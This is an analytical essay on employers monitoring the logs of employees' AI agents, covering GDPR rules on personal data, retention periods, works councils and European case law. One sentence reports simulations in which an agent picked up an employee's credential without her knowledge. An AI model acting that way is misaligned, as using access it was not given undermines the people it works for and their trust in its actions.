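Older monitoring mostly recorded people's hours and speed. Agent logs also preserve their unfinished thinking. An employee can fix a clumsy email before sending it, but a clumsy instruction to an agent is logged as soon as she presses enter, along with every attempt to correct it. Under Anthropic's default retention period for sessions on employees' computers, a manager could still read the payroll analyst's three corrections in 2032. By then, people will probably have forgotten that the work was due that night and how often agents of that generation got the month wrong.

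Employees also tell agents things they would not put in a report to their manager. Illingworth mentions health questions, applications for other jobs and grievances about a boss. Some of this is careless, but the analyst mentioned her hospital appointment to explain the deadline. Employees can reveal union organizing just as easily. After her experience at the clinic, Duong began working with other pharmacists to form a union. If she had asked a workplace agent to draft the invitation, her employer could have had the text, the time and perhaps the list of recipients. American labour law protects much of this activity, but an employee who has to prove retaliation starts at a disadvantage if her employer knew about the plan before her colleagues did. The topic restrictions in Anthropic's Smart Reports do not apply to full transcripts.

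The third risk is that the employee is blamed for the agent's mistakes. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. Agent logs can make the employee's control look greater than it was, because they record that she started the task, that the agent's output reached her screen, and that she let the agent continue.

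Agent logs do not show whether an employee had time to read what her agent produced. By August 2026, interactive agents at Anthropic were working six hours for every hour employees worked, and Wilmers and colleagues estimate that even non-technical staff would need half the working week to read everything their agents produced. An employer that expects that much delegation cannot reasonably treat every unread line as negligence. Yet managers readily blame the employee. Huxiu reports that one executive in Anthropic's interviews called a mediocre engineer with AI a public menace. In Canadian HR Reporter's *‘It was the AI, not me’* (2026), an employment lawyer discusses when employers should hold staff accountable for AI errors.

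Sometimes the employee is at fault. Anthropic's interviewers heard of heavy users who sent the IT department seven pages of AI-generated instructions, which colleagues called throwing a "Claude grenade". The sender spends seconds on such a message, but recipients may need more than ten minutes to understand it. A ranking by AI use would reward the sender because the sender's figures don't include the time other people lose.

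### What employers can fairly use logs for

Mac, Yelin and colleagues note in *Exposure to Workplace Surveillance among California Workers* that employers often defend monitoring as necessary to evaluate performance and the quality of work. Employers also have a financial reason to monitor agents, since one stuck in a loop can spend a lot of money before anyone notices. The quickest remedy is to ask the employee who started it, so the employer needs a name for that session but doesn't need to rank everyone else. Spending totals by team are enough for most budgeting.

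Logs can also show where people need training. If half the payroll department has to correct the agent about contractors, the company should probably change the agent's standing instructions or teach everyone a better prompt. A manager who looks at only one person's corrections could easily mistake a flaw in the agent for a flaw in the employee. The more accurate feedback that executives hoped for therefore depends on comparing sessions across a group, which works almost as well without employees' names.

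In an investigation, however, the employer needs to know who did what, and a full session log is often fairer to the employee than the fragments the employer would otherwise use. In the payroll case, only the session log can show that the agent opened the salary file and whether the analyst had asked it to. An employee would need the log even more if an agent had picked up her credential without her knowledge, as happened in Lim and Neo's simulations.

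More information does not guarantee a fair hearing, however. BT's managers had three months of messages and still reached a decision that the tribunal rejected. The employee also has to be able to use the evidence. Heil suggests that before a company turns AI reports into a management dashboard, it should be able to tell the people it measures whether they can see and challenge the reports. *Bossware Comes to California* argues that workers should have a legal right to see and correct their data and to appeal decisions. Without such access, the payroll analyst would have to rely on her employer to look for the session that clears her, and to do so before the retention period ends.

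## When is an agent's log personal data under the GDPR, and when may an employer keep it?

Some companies do not monitor their coding agents because they believe the GDPR forbids it. CPO Magazine's *Do AI Agents Have Rights?*, a 2026 opinion article, describes a company that would not collect data on what its developers did with company tools in company repositories. The article calls this overcorrection. It argues that agents have no dignity or employment rights, so their prompts, tool calls and outputs are "operational telemetry, not personal data deserving protection".

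An employee wrote most of the prompts in the agent's log, and the tool calls follow from what she asked for. The log can therefore be about her, even though the agent itself is not a data subject, the GDPR's term for a person whom data is about.

### What makes a log entry personal data

Article 4(1) of the GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person. This includes information about a person's work as well as their private life, whether a person or a machine produced it. Norway applies the same text through the European Economic Area, and the United Kingdom kept it, with amendments, after leaving the EU.

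The employee is usually easy to identify, since most products attach her email address to the session. Whether information relates to her is less obvious, but the Court of Justice of the EU interprets "relating to" broadly. In *Nowak* (2017), it held that a candidate's written exam answers are his personal data because they reflect his knowledge, thinking and judgment. A developer's prompts and corrections reveal much the same about her.

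A single tool call reveals less about an employee, but if it belongs to a session she started, it shows what was done on her instructions, and her employer can use it against her. If an agent runs every night under its own account, with no employee directing it, its log probably isn't about any employee, although it may contain a lot of customer data. "Operational telemetry" is a fair description of such logs.

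In *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, lists the employees who use agents among the people whose data an agent may process, and warns that logs and metadata allow detailed profiles of their behaviour. The risk is greater when one language model serves several departments, because its logs combine prompts from all of them. The AEPD also counts logs as a privacy safeguard, because they deter abuse and let an organization trace what an agent did with personal data. But it considers them "hyper-surveillance" when they record more about users than privacy and security require.

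The AEPD distinguishes risks, which may never materialize, from impacts that are certain. An employer that records everything a person communicates harms that person's rights even if nobody leaks or misuses the record. Good security alone therefore doesn't answer an objection to a prompt archive.

Employers can still monitor their agents, and *CPO Magazine*'s practical advice is sound despite its mistake about definitions. The article recommends that companies tell developers they can't use AI tools invisibly, document the monitoring, and explain why they need it. The GDPR requires all three, along with several other things.

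A software company with 200 developers might want to record every prompt they give their coding agents, under their names, and keep the records for a year so that it can investigate if an agent deletes data or leaks a password.

### When codes replace the names

The company could replace each developer's name with a code and store the key separately. This is called pseudonymisation, and it makes the log safer to handle. But the log is still personal data for the company, because the company can use the key to identify the developers.

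Whether the log is personal data for anyone else depends on whether they can find out who it is about. The leading case is *EDPS v SRB*, which the Court of Justice decided in September 2025. After the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed in 2017, the Single Resolution Board, the EU body that deals with failing banks, invited former shareholders and creditors to comment on its preliminary decision about compensation. It passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte in coded form, without first telling the people who had written them.

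According to the CJEU's press release, *Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept of personal data* (2025), a personal opinion by its nature relates to its author, so nobody has to analyse its content, purpose or effect to show that it does. The Court also held that coded data is not personal data for everyone in every case, because the coding may effectively prevent a recipient from identifying the people concerned. The Board nevertheless had to tell the authors about Deloitte, because the duty to inform depends on whether the organization collecting the data can identify people at the time of collection.

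The judgment concerned the data protection regulation for EU institutions, but that regulation defines personal data in the same way as the GDPR. So if the software company sends coded prompts to an outside firm that tests automated monitors, and the firm has no realistic way of identifying the developers, the firm may not be handling personal data. The company must still tell the developers about the transfer.

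Prompts make this hard to rely on because developers mention colleagues, ticket numbers and file paths in them. If the code is public, anyone can also see who submitted which change and when, so a recipient could match a prompt about a particular bug with the person who fixed it an hour later.

The GDPR's definition of personal data may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package called the Digital Omnibus. According to *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026), it would amend the GDPR and several other digital laws to cut companies' compliance costs. The Commission wanted to write the relative approach into the definition, so that information would not be personal data for an organization that could not reasonably identify the person, even if someone else could.

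The member states did not accept this. They agreed their position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) reports that they would keep the present definition and add wording on pseudonymisation. Negotiations with the European Parliament come next, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. Members of Parliament have tabled many amendments of their own, and the campaign group noyb analysed more than 1,000 of those on the GDPR and online privacy for its *Ranking*.

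The current definition therefore still applies. The outcome matters to vendors and outside reviewers who receive coded logs, but it makes little difference to the software company, which can identify its own developers under either wording.

### A legal basis for keeping prompts

An employer needs one of the six legal bases in Article 6 of the GDPR to keep a log that contains personal data. Consent is a weak basis at work because an employee must give it freely, and a developer who worries about her next appraisal may feel unable to refuse. For this reason, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, called employee consent problematic in its 2020 guidelines. A developer could also withdraw her consent at any time, which would leave gaps in the log.

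If a law requires the company to keep logs, that provides another legal basis. Otherwise, most private employers rely on legitimate interest. They must identify a real and specific interest, show that the processing is necessary for it, and check that the employees' interests and rights do not outweigh it.

The software company easily passes the first step, because wanting to know why an agent deleted a database is a better reason than most. The AEPD accepts that extra security processing around agents can rest on legitimate interest if it really serves security and is necessary and proportionate.

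Necessity is harder to show. The company has a good case for keeping some text, because reviewers often need the prompt to judge what an agent did, but a much weaker case for keeping all of it for a year. It would have to explain why it could not, for example, keep the text for a few weeks, and longer only when a monitor had flagged the session. If most incidents are discovered within a month or two, keeping the text beyond that would mostly give the company more information about its developers.

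Amazon failed the final step, the balance, in France. In January 2024 the French data protection authority, the CNIL, announced a €32 million fine against the company's French warehouse business. The CNIL objected to indicators that tracked how fast workers scanned items and when their scanners were inactive (Insurance Journal, 2024). It also considered 31 days too long to keep all the data and resulting statistics for every worker. Amazon disagreed with the fine.

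According to the Law Society of Ireland's *Watching the clock*, the CNIL found that Amazon could not rely on legitimate interest as a legal basis for three of the indicators. Amazon already had many other real-time figures for managing quality and safety, and the system effectively made workers account for every short break.

The software company is in a better position than Amazon was if it never uses the prompts to measure productivity. But it wants to keep its data almost twelve times as long as Amazon did, and free text is usually more revealing than scanner times. Developers may also object under Article 21 on grounds relating to their own situation, and the company would then have to show compelling reasons to continue.

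### Using the log for one purpose

An employer must say in advance why it is collecting data, and may not later use the data in a way that is incompatible with that purpose. Article 6(4) lists the factors for judging compatibility: the link between the old and new purposes, the context in which the employer collected the data, how sensitive the data is, the consequences for the person, and any safeguards such as encryption.

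If the software company collects prompts to investigate its agents, it can probably also use them to improve the agents' permissions. Using the same prompts to appraise the developers is very different, because the developers had no reason to expect it and could receive a lower bonus or be dismissed as a result. The company must justify appraisal as a separate purpose from the start, which would be difficult after the Amazon decision.

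The Italian data protection authority, the Garante, decided a similar case in May 2021. An employee of the municipality of Bolzano learned during disciplinary proceedings that his employer had recorded his visits to Facebook and YouTube. According to the published decision, a union agreement let managers ask the network administrator for targeted checks. As Global Referral Group explains, indiscriminate monitoring of browsing was unlawful even with such an agreement, and the municipality had to pay €84,000.

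### Collecting no more than the purpose requires

Data minimisation limits the employer to data that is adequate, relevant and necessary for the stated purpose. Collecting every prompt fits this limit poorly, because developers also use their agents for tasks unrelated to code. Eurofound's *Employee monitoring* (2024), an article from the EU agency for working conditions, notes that minimisation is difficult with technologies that gather large amounts of data by design.

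The CNIL applied the rule strictly on 19 December 2024, when it fined a French real estate company €40,000. Lewis Silkin (2025), a law firm, reports that two cameras continuously recorded employees with sound, including where they took breaks. Software on the computers of people working from home counted them as inactive after 3 to 15 minutes without keyboard or mouse use. It also timed their visits to websites the company had classed as productive or unproductive, and took regular screenshots, which the CNIL considered close to permanent surveillance, according to Hogan Lovells. Arthur Cox adds that the company used the software on some employees' computers from September 2021 to October 2022.

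Stored prompts are less intrusive than screenshots if a developer uses the agent only now and then, but the difference shrinks if she writes most of her code through it.

The AEPD's guidance lists technical measures that employers can use to reduce the amount of text they keep. Legally, an employer has to compare what it collects with what its investigators use. If it stores half a million sessions in a year and its investigators open 40, it will have trouble justifying keeping the rest.

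### Why a year is hard to defend

The GDPR sets no fixed time limit for logs. An employer may keep data in identifiable form only for as long as the purpose requires, and it must be able to justify the period it chose. The closest precedent for storing prompts for a year is Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 29 aprile 2025* (2025), a decision against the regional government of Lombardy.

For network security, the Region of Lombardy logged every website its employees visited and every blocked site they tried to visit, and kept the logs for 365 days. One contractor knew only the network address behind each visit, another knew which machine used that address, and a third knew which employee had the machine. The Region allowed this information to be combined only after a serious security alert or at a court's request. No alert had been serious enough in the previous twelve months, and the Region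 said it had never used the logs to check an employee's behaviour.

The Garante gave the Region credit for these precautions but still found the system disproportionate. Splitting the data among contractors did not prevent identification, because all of them worked for the Region and it could have the pieces put together. The Region had based the period on studies of security incidents and on advice from other authorities, and even that was not enough to justify general, preventive collection over a whole year. The Garante ordered it to:

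- keep identifiable browsing logs for no more than 90 days, and anonymise anything it kept for longer
- anonymise records of attempts to open blocked sites
- investigate alerts at the level of a department first, and look at an individual workstation only if that failed
- encrypt the names of the employees assigned to each machine
- restrict access to a small number of specifically authorized people

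The Lombardy Region had also kept email metadata, such as senders, recipients and subject lines, for 90 days. Under the Garante's guidance, 21 days is the normal limit for keeping this data to run a mail system. Under Italian labour law, an employer that wants to keep it longer generally needs an agreement with the unions first, and the Region had none when it started. The Garante found a violation even though the Region explained that Microsoft had set the 90-day period and that the Region's administrators could not shorten it.

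An employer that keeps a vendor's default retention period has to justify that period itself; the vendor does not. Anthropic's default for transcripts from employees' own computers is six years, more than twenty times the limit imposed on Lombardy for browsing logs.

The fine was €50,000. DLA Piper (2025) breaks it down into €25,000 for the browsing logs, €20,000 for the email metadata and €5,000 for helpdesk tickets, some of which went back to 2016. The firm notes that public bodies tend to receive lower fines than private companies, so a company that did the same might have paid considerably more.

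The software company can already use its version history to find which change introduced a fault. It needs the prompt only to find out whether the developer asked for that change, and only for a minority of faults. This weakens the argument it could make for keeping prompts longer than 90 days, which is that a coding agent's bad change may go unnoticed for months, whereas most people would expect a security team to spot a visit to a malicious website sooner. The 90-day period does not bind authorities elsewhere in Europe, since the Garante relied partly on Italian labour law, but it is a sensible starting point for identifiable prompts, with longer storage for sessions under investigation.

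### What employees must be told and can ask to see

Before logging starts, the company has to tell its developers what it will store, why, on what legal basis, for how long, and who will receive it. A sentence in the staff handbook saying that "systems may be monitored" gives far too little of this information. If the prompts go to an outside AI provider, the AEPD expects the employer to inform both the people who use the agent and any customers whose data it handles. In the Amazon case, the CNIL also found that the company had not properly informed workers before collecting data from their scanners.

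Employees can ask for a copy of their data under Article 15. The AEPD says that a duly justified access request may cover an employee's prompts, and that organizations should design their logs so that they can answer such requests. The payroll analyst could therefore request the log of the session that clears her, although the employer may remove information about other people.

People whose data an agent reads have rights too. In a 2023 case against the Finnish bank Pankki S, a customer wanted to know which employees had looked at his account. The Court of Justice held that he was entitled to know when and why they had done so, but not normally to know their names. By the same reasoning, a colleague whose salary the agent read could find out that this had happened, but would not necessarily learn who had been using the agent.

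The Digital Omnibus could weaken the right of access. The Commission proposed letting organizations refuse requests from people who abuse the right for purposes other than protecting their data, and an employer might accuse an employee of such abuse for making a request during a dismissal dispute. *Geplante Änderungen der DSGVO* (Turki, 2026), an article on the news site netzpolitik.org, reports on a European Trade Union Institute study that concludes the proposal would weaken employees' data protection rights. The institute represents the union side, but its concern has a basis in practice, since Uber drivers have used access requests to defend their rights as workers.

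### Health remarks, automated flags and the impact assessment

Article 9 gives extra protection to data about health, union membership, religion, political opinions and a few other subjects. An employer may process such data only under one of the article's specific exceptions, which do not include legitimate interest. The payroll analyst's mention of her hospital appointment put health data into the log.

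In a 2023 case between Meta and the German competition authority, the Court of Justice ruled on data sets that mix sensitive and ordinary data. If an organization collects the two together and can't separate them at the time of collection, the prohibition on processing sensitive data applies to the whole set, even if only one item is sensitive. It is uncertain how far this rule reaches, because the case concerned a social network's tracking of its users, and a literal reading would make most companies' email archives unlawful. Still, the rule gives the software company a strong reason to filter prompts before storing them. Italian law has also, since 1970, barred employers from gathering facts that are irrelevant to a worker's professional aptitude, even through somebody else.

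Article 22 restricts decisions made solely by automated means that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Storing prompts is not an automated decision. If an automated monitor flags a session and a reviewer then reads it with an open mind, the reviewer makes the decision, but if she approves every flag without looking, the company can hardly claim that she was involved. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the Court of Justice treated a credit score as a decision in itself where lenders relied heavily on it. A monitor's risk score for a developer could also count as a decision if managers routinely act on it. To judge whether an effect is significant, the AEPD looks at whether it significantly alters someone's circumstances or choices, lasts a long time, or leads to exclusion or discrimination. Suspending an agent for ten minutes would not normally qualify, but automatically locking a developer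 out of the tools she needs for her job might.

The company also needs a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), a written analysis of the risks and the measures against them. The AEPD does not think every use of an agent requires one, but keeping prompts linked to employees' names for a year almost certainly does. In the Lombardy case, the Garante concluded that both the email metadata and the browsing logs had required a DPIA, because employees are vulnerable in relation to their employer and systematic logging can reveal what they do.

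An employer should complete its data protection impact assessment before monitoring begins. Lombardy carried out its assessments during the investigation, and the Garante still counted the earlier period as a violation. The French real estate company had done no assessment, and Enforcement Tracker lists this among its breaches, along with failing to inform employees and to keep data secure. Where appropriate, the employer should also ask employees or their representatives for their views. Many countries give works councils much stronger rights than that.

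### Bărbulescu v Romania

Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds the United Kingdom and Norway as well as the EU's member states, also protects employees' privacy at work. The main judgment on monitoring is *Bărbulescu v Romania*, from September 2017. Bogdan Bărbulescu, a sales engineer, had set up a Yahoo Messenger account at his employer's request to answer customers. The employer's rules banned personal use of company equipment. In July 2007 the employer recorded his messages for about a week, confronted him with a 45-page transcript that included intimate messages to his fiancée, and dismissed him.

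The Romanian courts sided with the employer, but the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights found, by eleven votes to six, that they had failed to protect the employee's private life and correspondence. It held that an employer's instructions "cannot reduce private social life in the workplace to zero". It also listed the factors that national courts should examine, and these apply fairly naturally to stored prompts.

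| Factor | The software company's plan |
|---|---|
| Clear notice in advance that monitoring may take place, and of what kind | The developers have to know that the company stores the full text of their prompts, and not just usage figures |
| Extent of the monitoring and degree of intrusion | Poor: all content, from all developers, for a year. A small group of authorized readers would help |
| Legitimate reasons, with stronger ones needed for content than for metadata | Strong for lost data and leaked passwords, weak for general curiosity about how people work |
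| Less intrusive alternatives | Shorter storage, or text from flagged sessions only |
| Consequences for the employee and use of the results | Mild if the company corrects the agent's permissions, serious if it disciplines the developer |
| Safeguards, especially against reading content without prior notice | Needs written rules on who may open a session and why, and a record of each time somebody does |

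The judges added that an employee must be able to challenge the monitoring in court. They did not say how much weight each factor has, so an employer can't simply make up for excessive monitoring by giving good notice.

The comparison is debatable. Bărbulescu was writing to his fiancée and others close to him, while a developer is instructing her employer's software, so a court might reasonably decide that she can expect less privacy when she asks for a unit test. But the Garante cited *Bărbulescu* in the Lombardy case for the principle that the line between work and private life is not always clear, particularly when people work from home. Employees who use one agent for everything from code to travel bookings will often mix the two.

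### The regulator's advice in the United Kingdom

The British regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), applies the same principles in more practical terms in its October 2023 guidance on monitoring workers. Employers should have a clearly defined purpose, choose the least intrusive way to achieve it and tell workers about the monitoring in language they can understand. They must carry out a DPIA if the monitoring is likely to put workers' rights at high risk. The ICO considers consent usually inappropriate because of the imbalance of power, and notes that people expect more privacy at home than in the office. A British company that stored a year of prompts from developers working at home would have to take that expectation into account.

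The ICO published a report on agentic AI before the AEPD did, according to Inside Privacy. The report is an early look at the technology, not formal guidance. The ICO says organizations remain responsible for what their agents do with personal data, and it warns against defining an agent's purposes so broadly that almost any use of data would fit. Employers could make the same mistake with the log if they gave their purpose for keeping it as "improving our use of AI", which would cover a security investigation, a training course and a round of redundancies.

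British law now differs from the EU's in a few places. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 permits significant automated decisions in more situations, provided that people are told about them, can contest them and can have a human intervene. The limits are tighter for sensitive data. The two systems have moved closer on coded data, and Mondaq describes the approach in *EDPS v SRB* as more in line with the ICO's existing approach. Under that approach, the same log can be personal data for the employer and anonymous for an outsider.

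## What say do employees and their representatives have in Europe?

Most GDPR rights belong to the individual, and few employees want to start a dispute with their employer over log files. Labour law in much of Europe lets elected representatives act for them. A German works council can block monitoring technology until it agrees to the terms, but representatives in most other countries only have a right to be informed and consulted.

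### Germany's test for monitoring technology

Employees can elect a works council in any German workplace with at least five permanent staff, though many never do. Section 87(1) no. 6 of the Works Constitution Act gives the council a right of co-determination over technical devices "intended" to monitor employees' conduct or performance, so the employer needs its agreement to introduce or use one. The Bundestag's research service notes that the Act has no equally explicit rule for other digital technology, so the council's say over a tool depends largely on whether the tool counts as monitoring.

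According to the legal publisher Haufe, this rule applies whenever the technology makes monitoring possible, whether or not the employer wants to monitor anybody. Hornung and Lurtz (2018), who drafted key points for works agreements on digital factory technology, describe this objective test as settled case law. It goes back to a 1975 decision of the Federal Labour Court (Bundesarbeitsgericht).

The judges have applied the test broadly. The Bundesarbeitsgericht's *Mitbestimmung bei Einrichtung und Betrieb einer Facebookseite* (2016) concerned a blood donation service whose Facebook page let visitors post comments about its staff. The service needed the works council's agreement for the comment function, even though members of the public did the observing and Facebook ran the software. In 2018, in a dispute over an attendance list in Excel, the court refused to make an exception for trivial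 cases. In July 2024 it applied the rule to headsets that let a shop's managers listen in on staff, although nobody recorded the conversations. An employer would therefore probably need the council's agreement for an automated monitor that checks agent sessions as they happen and stores nothing, if a supervisor could see whose session it was checking.

A session log with an employee's email address on it easily meets the test, as does a dashboard of messages and spending per person, even if it shows no prompt text. Removing the names may not change this for a small team, because the court has extended the right to data about groups where pressure on the group reaches each member. The payroll analyst's team of four could well be such a group. An agent that no employee directs would normally fall outside the rule.

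A function that the employer has bought but not switched on, such as Anthropic's Smart Reports, is harder to classify. A works council could argue that the employer can start monitoring with one click. The employer could answer that the council will have its say when somebody proposes switching the function on. The two sides can avoid this argument by listing the permitted settings in their agreement.

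Bitkom (2023), the German digital industry's association, asked the Bundestag to limit the right to cases where an employer actually uses data to monitor conduct or performance. Bitkom has a point, because almost all business software records who did what, and the present test covers tools that hardly anyone would call surveillance. For agent logs, though, this limit would involve the council too late, because it would first have to notice that monitoring was happening. The payroll analyst's session reached her appraisal through several small steps, and her employer installed no new technology for any of them.

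### When the employer goes ahead anyway

If the employer and the council cannot agree, either can take the matter to a conciliation board. Each side appoints the same number of members, a neutral person chairs the board, and its decision replaces the agreement. The council therefore has no permanent veto, but it can delay the system and influence the terms, which usually matters a good deal to an employer with a planned launch date.

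An employer that starts logging without an agreement risks a court order to stop. The Act does not expressly provide for such an order in every case, but the Federal Labour Court has recognised a general right to one since 1994. A teaching case from Ruhr-Universität Bochum sets out the arguments for and against that right. Covington's *German co-determination framework for employers* (2026) advises companies to work out early whether they must involve the works council in an AI project.

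An employer that loses a dispute with the works council over an unauthorised agent log could still use that log to win a dismissal case. In June 2023 the Federal Labour Court dealt with a foundry worker whose employer accused him of leaving the site before a shift and still claiming pay for it. The employer relied on footage from an openly visible camera at the gate. The court held that judges could consider such footage even if the surveillance had breached data protection law, because the employer was alleging deliberate misconduct. It added that a works agreement cannot bar a court from using evidence.

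### ChatGPT in Hamburg

In January 2024 the Hamburg Labour Court ruled in a case about ChatGPT. Orrick's *AI and German Co-Determination* (2024) describes the ruling as the first on how some of these rights apply to ChatGPT. The employer, a global manufacturer of medical technology (Fingerle and Schubert, 2024), encouraged staff to use generative AI voluntarily, through a web browser, with private accounts they paid for themselves. Its published guidelines required staff to label work produced with AI, according to the law firm SKW Schwarz. The group works council asked for an interim injunction to make the employer block ChatGPT.

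The court refused the works council's request, for reasons that Schulke and Papke summarize in *Germany*, an article for the law firm Littler. It held that the guidelines concerned how employees did their work, which is outside the council's right of co-determination over conduct in the workplace. The council had also invoked its rights on health protection, but the court saw no concrete danger. On monitoring, the court found that the employer had not installed ChatGPT or provided company accounts, and could not look into employees' private accounts. The browser did record visits to ChatGPT and could count as monitoring technology, but the company already had a group works agreement on browsers.

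Co-determination did not apply because the employer had no usage data from ChatGPT. Schulke and Papke expect it to apply to company accounts. The headset ruling six months later supports this view, since the managers' ability to listen was enough to trigger it in that case. The employer's logging triggers the right, regardless of which AI model is used.

The Hamburg arrangement needed the least consent, but it put work into private accounts where the employer could oversee nothing. A company that moves its staff to business accounts so that it can investigate agents' mistakes has to negotiate. Few employers of office agents could copy the Hamburg arrangement, because an agent that opens the payroll database, for example, needs company permissions, and the database will log what it does. The ruling also doesn't bind other courts, because it came from a court of first instance in interim proceedings.

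The Hamburg judges pointed out that, even without co-determination, employers must inform and consult the works council about planned uses of AI under section 90, which mentions AI expressly. A breach does not entitle the council to an injunction. Since 2021, a council that has to assess AI can also bring in an expert at the employer's expense without proving that it needs one. This matters when the council needs to know what a compliance interface returns by default.

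### What a works agreement cannot permit

When the negotiations succeed, the employer and the council sign a works agreement that covers the whole workforce. Article 88 of the GDPR allows national laws and collective agreements, including works agreements, to set more specific rules for employees' data. Those rules must include suitable and specific measures to protect employees' dignity, interests and fundamental rights, particularly where they deal with monitoring systems. Two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice have largely ended German employers' hopes that a works agreement could also serve as a legal basis for processing that the GDPR would not otherwise allow.

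The earlier judgment, C-34/21 of March 2023, concerned live-streamed school lessons in the German state of Hesse during the pandemic. The education ministry asked pupils or their parents for consent but not the teachers, because a state law allowed employers to process data necessary for the employment relationship. The Court held that a national rule qualifies under Article 88 only if it contains the required safeguards and adds something specific to the GDPR, rather than just repeating its general condition of necessity. The ruling also cast doubt on the nearly identical provision in Germany's federal data protection act, which employers had long relied on.

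In December 2024 the Court of Justice ruled on a works agreement in case C-65/23. A German company was testing the personnel software Workday, and its works council had agreed to allow the test with a short list of data, such as names, workplaces and business telephone numbers. The company also sent salaries, home addresses, tax numbers and other details to its parent company, and the chair of the works council sued. The Court held that a works agreement must comply with the rest of the GDPR as well as with Article 88, including the rules on necessity, legal basis and sensitive data. National courts must be able to review that compliance fully, however carefully the two sides negotiated. In May 2025 the Federal Labour Court awarded the chair €200 for losing control of the data that the agreement did not cover.

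A works council therefore cannot waive its colleagues' protection. If it agreed to let the employer keep every prompt for six years, a developer could still ask a court whether that was necessary. Courts have reasons to take a negotiated agreement seriously, because the people who signed it know the workplace and may have rejected less sensible options. But the employer still has to justify its purpose for keeping the prompts and how long it keeps them.

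German law already limited employee monitoring before these judgments. In the Bundesarbeitsgericht's *1 ABR 46/15* (2017), an insurer wanted to compile statistics on its claims staff's workload, using software that would have recorded, stored and analysed each employee's individual steps throughout the working day. The court called this a serious intrusion into their personality rights and found that the employer's interests did not justify it, even under a works agreement. Agent logs are less comprehensive when people use agents only for some tasks, but for someone who works through agents all day, a table of her sessions, costs and corrections would be uncomfortably close to the insurer's statistics.

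### Copilot at Microsoft

Microsoft (2024) describes how it negotiated with its own works councils before giving Copilot to its employees. The German council initially resisted because it was concerned that Copilot's answers could assess individual employees or draw conclusions about them that the data didn't support. For example, Copilot might summarise a meeting and rank the people in it by performance if someone asked. The engineers discussed this with the council and looked for ways to deal with it in the product.

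The German council then agreed to a "tolerance phase", in which Microsoft could deploy Copilot under restrictions while the council continued its review. Some council members used Copilot in the first wave and passed their observations to the engineers. In France, where employers normally have to present all the details before a consultation, Microsoft admitted that it did not have all the answers. The French councils nominated members to a technology committee that met weekly to examine new products, and they approved further deployment in February 2024. The Dutch council was the last to agree.

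For software that changes every month, tolerance works better than a single decision. But as the Workday case illustrates, the employer may already be transferring employees' data while the council is still finding out what it has agreed to. A tolerance phase therefore needs an end date and a list of permitted data, and the council must be able to withdraw.

Microsoft sells Copilot and has an interest in showing that works councils can accept it, so its account is weak evidence of how satisfied the councils were. The reported disagreement was also about what Copilot might generate about employees. Microsoft does not describe what the councils obtained regarding the stored prompts that compliance staff can search in Purview.

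### Clauses for agent logs

The Bundesarbeitsgericht's *1 ABR 31/19* (2021) is more useful for the wording of a real agreement, because it reproduces parts of a company's 2010 framework agreement on IT systems. Under the agreement, the works council could demand negotiations whenever an application, or checks on performance and behaviour, caused problems. The company needed the council's consent before it first used special programs to query particularly sensitive data, and it had to bind outside contractors to the agreement. The table adapts similar clauses to agent logs and applies them to the payroll analyst's session.

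| Clause | Possible terms | Effect in the payroll case |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted purposes | Investigating agent failures and security incidents, and controlling spending by department | Finance sees the department's bill but no ranking of users |
| No performance evaluation | No use of logs for appraisal, pay, promotion or comparisons between employees | The team leader cannot cite what the session cost |
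| Access | A few named reviewers, a written reason and a record each time somebody opens a session | The team leader cannot read the session |
| Settings | A list of active functions, with the council's consent for any change | Nobody can quietly turn on reports with names |
| Retention | Text for 30 days, longer only for sessions under investigation | The hospital remark disappears within weeks |
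| Audits | The council inspects the record of access twice a year, with an expert if it wants one | The council can find out who opened her session, and why |

The ban on performance evaluation is the hardest of these clauses to write. A safety reviewer may discover that an employee told an agent to erase evidence, and few employers would sign a clause requiring them to ignore it. The agreement can except concrete suspicions of serious misconduct and require a council member to be present when somebody opens the log under the employee's name. A vague exception for "breaches of duty" would defeat the ban, because a manager can describe slow or careless work as a breach.

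Deleting the text after a short period protects employees more reliably than promising not to use it, because a works agreement cannot keep evidence out of court. But the employer also gives up more, because some failures come to light only after the text has been deleted.

The council needs information to check that the employer keeps its commitments. *Regulating AI at Work* (2026) proposes collective data access for representative bodies as part of their existing consultation rights. For agent logs, the record of who opened which session will usually be enough. Letting the council read the prompts themselves would expose private details, such as the analyst's hospital appointment, to more people.

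### Italy and Norway

Like the German rule, Article 4 of Italy's Workers' Statute covers equipment that makes remote monitoring of employees possible, even if the employer has another purpose. The employer may use such equipment only for organisational or production needs, safety at work, or the protection of company assets, and must first reach an agreement with the union representatives. If they refuse, the employer can apply to the labour inspectorate, a public authority, which makes the final decision that a conciliation board would make in Germany.

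Since 2015 the Statute has exempted tools that employees use to do their work. An employer could argue that an agent is such a tool, and would probably be right. But that argument does not cover a long archive of prompts, because the employee does not need the archive to do her job. The Italian regulator reasoned similarly about the Lombardy Region's email records. Italian law is less strict about how employers use data once they have collected it. An employer may use lawfully collected data for all purposes connected with the employment relationship, including discipline, if it has properly informed its staff and complies with data protection law.

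A 2018 Norwegian regulation forbids employers to monitor employees' use of electronic equipment, including the internet, except to administer the company's network or to detect or clear up security breaches in it. An agreement between an employer and the unions cannot weaken these rules. The Working Environment Act also requires employers to discuss control measures with employee representatives before introducing them and to re-evaluate the measures regularly, but the representatives cannot veto them.

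Norway's data protection authority, Datatilsynet, considered this rule in a 2024 project with the university NTNU on Microsoft's Copilot. An employer that went through stored Copilot conversations to track individuals would be monitoring their use of equipment and would need one of the two permitted purposes, which do not include appraisal.

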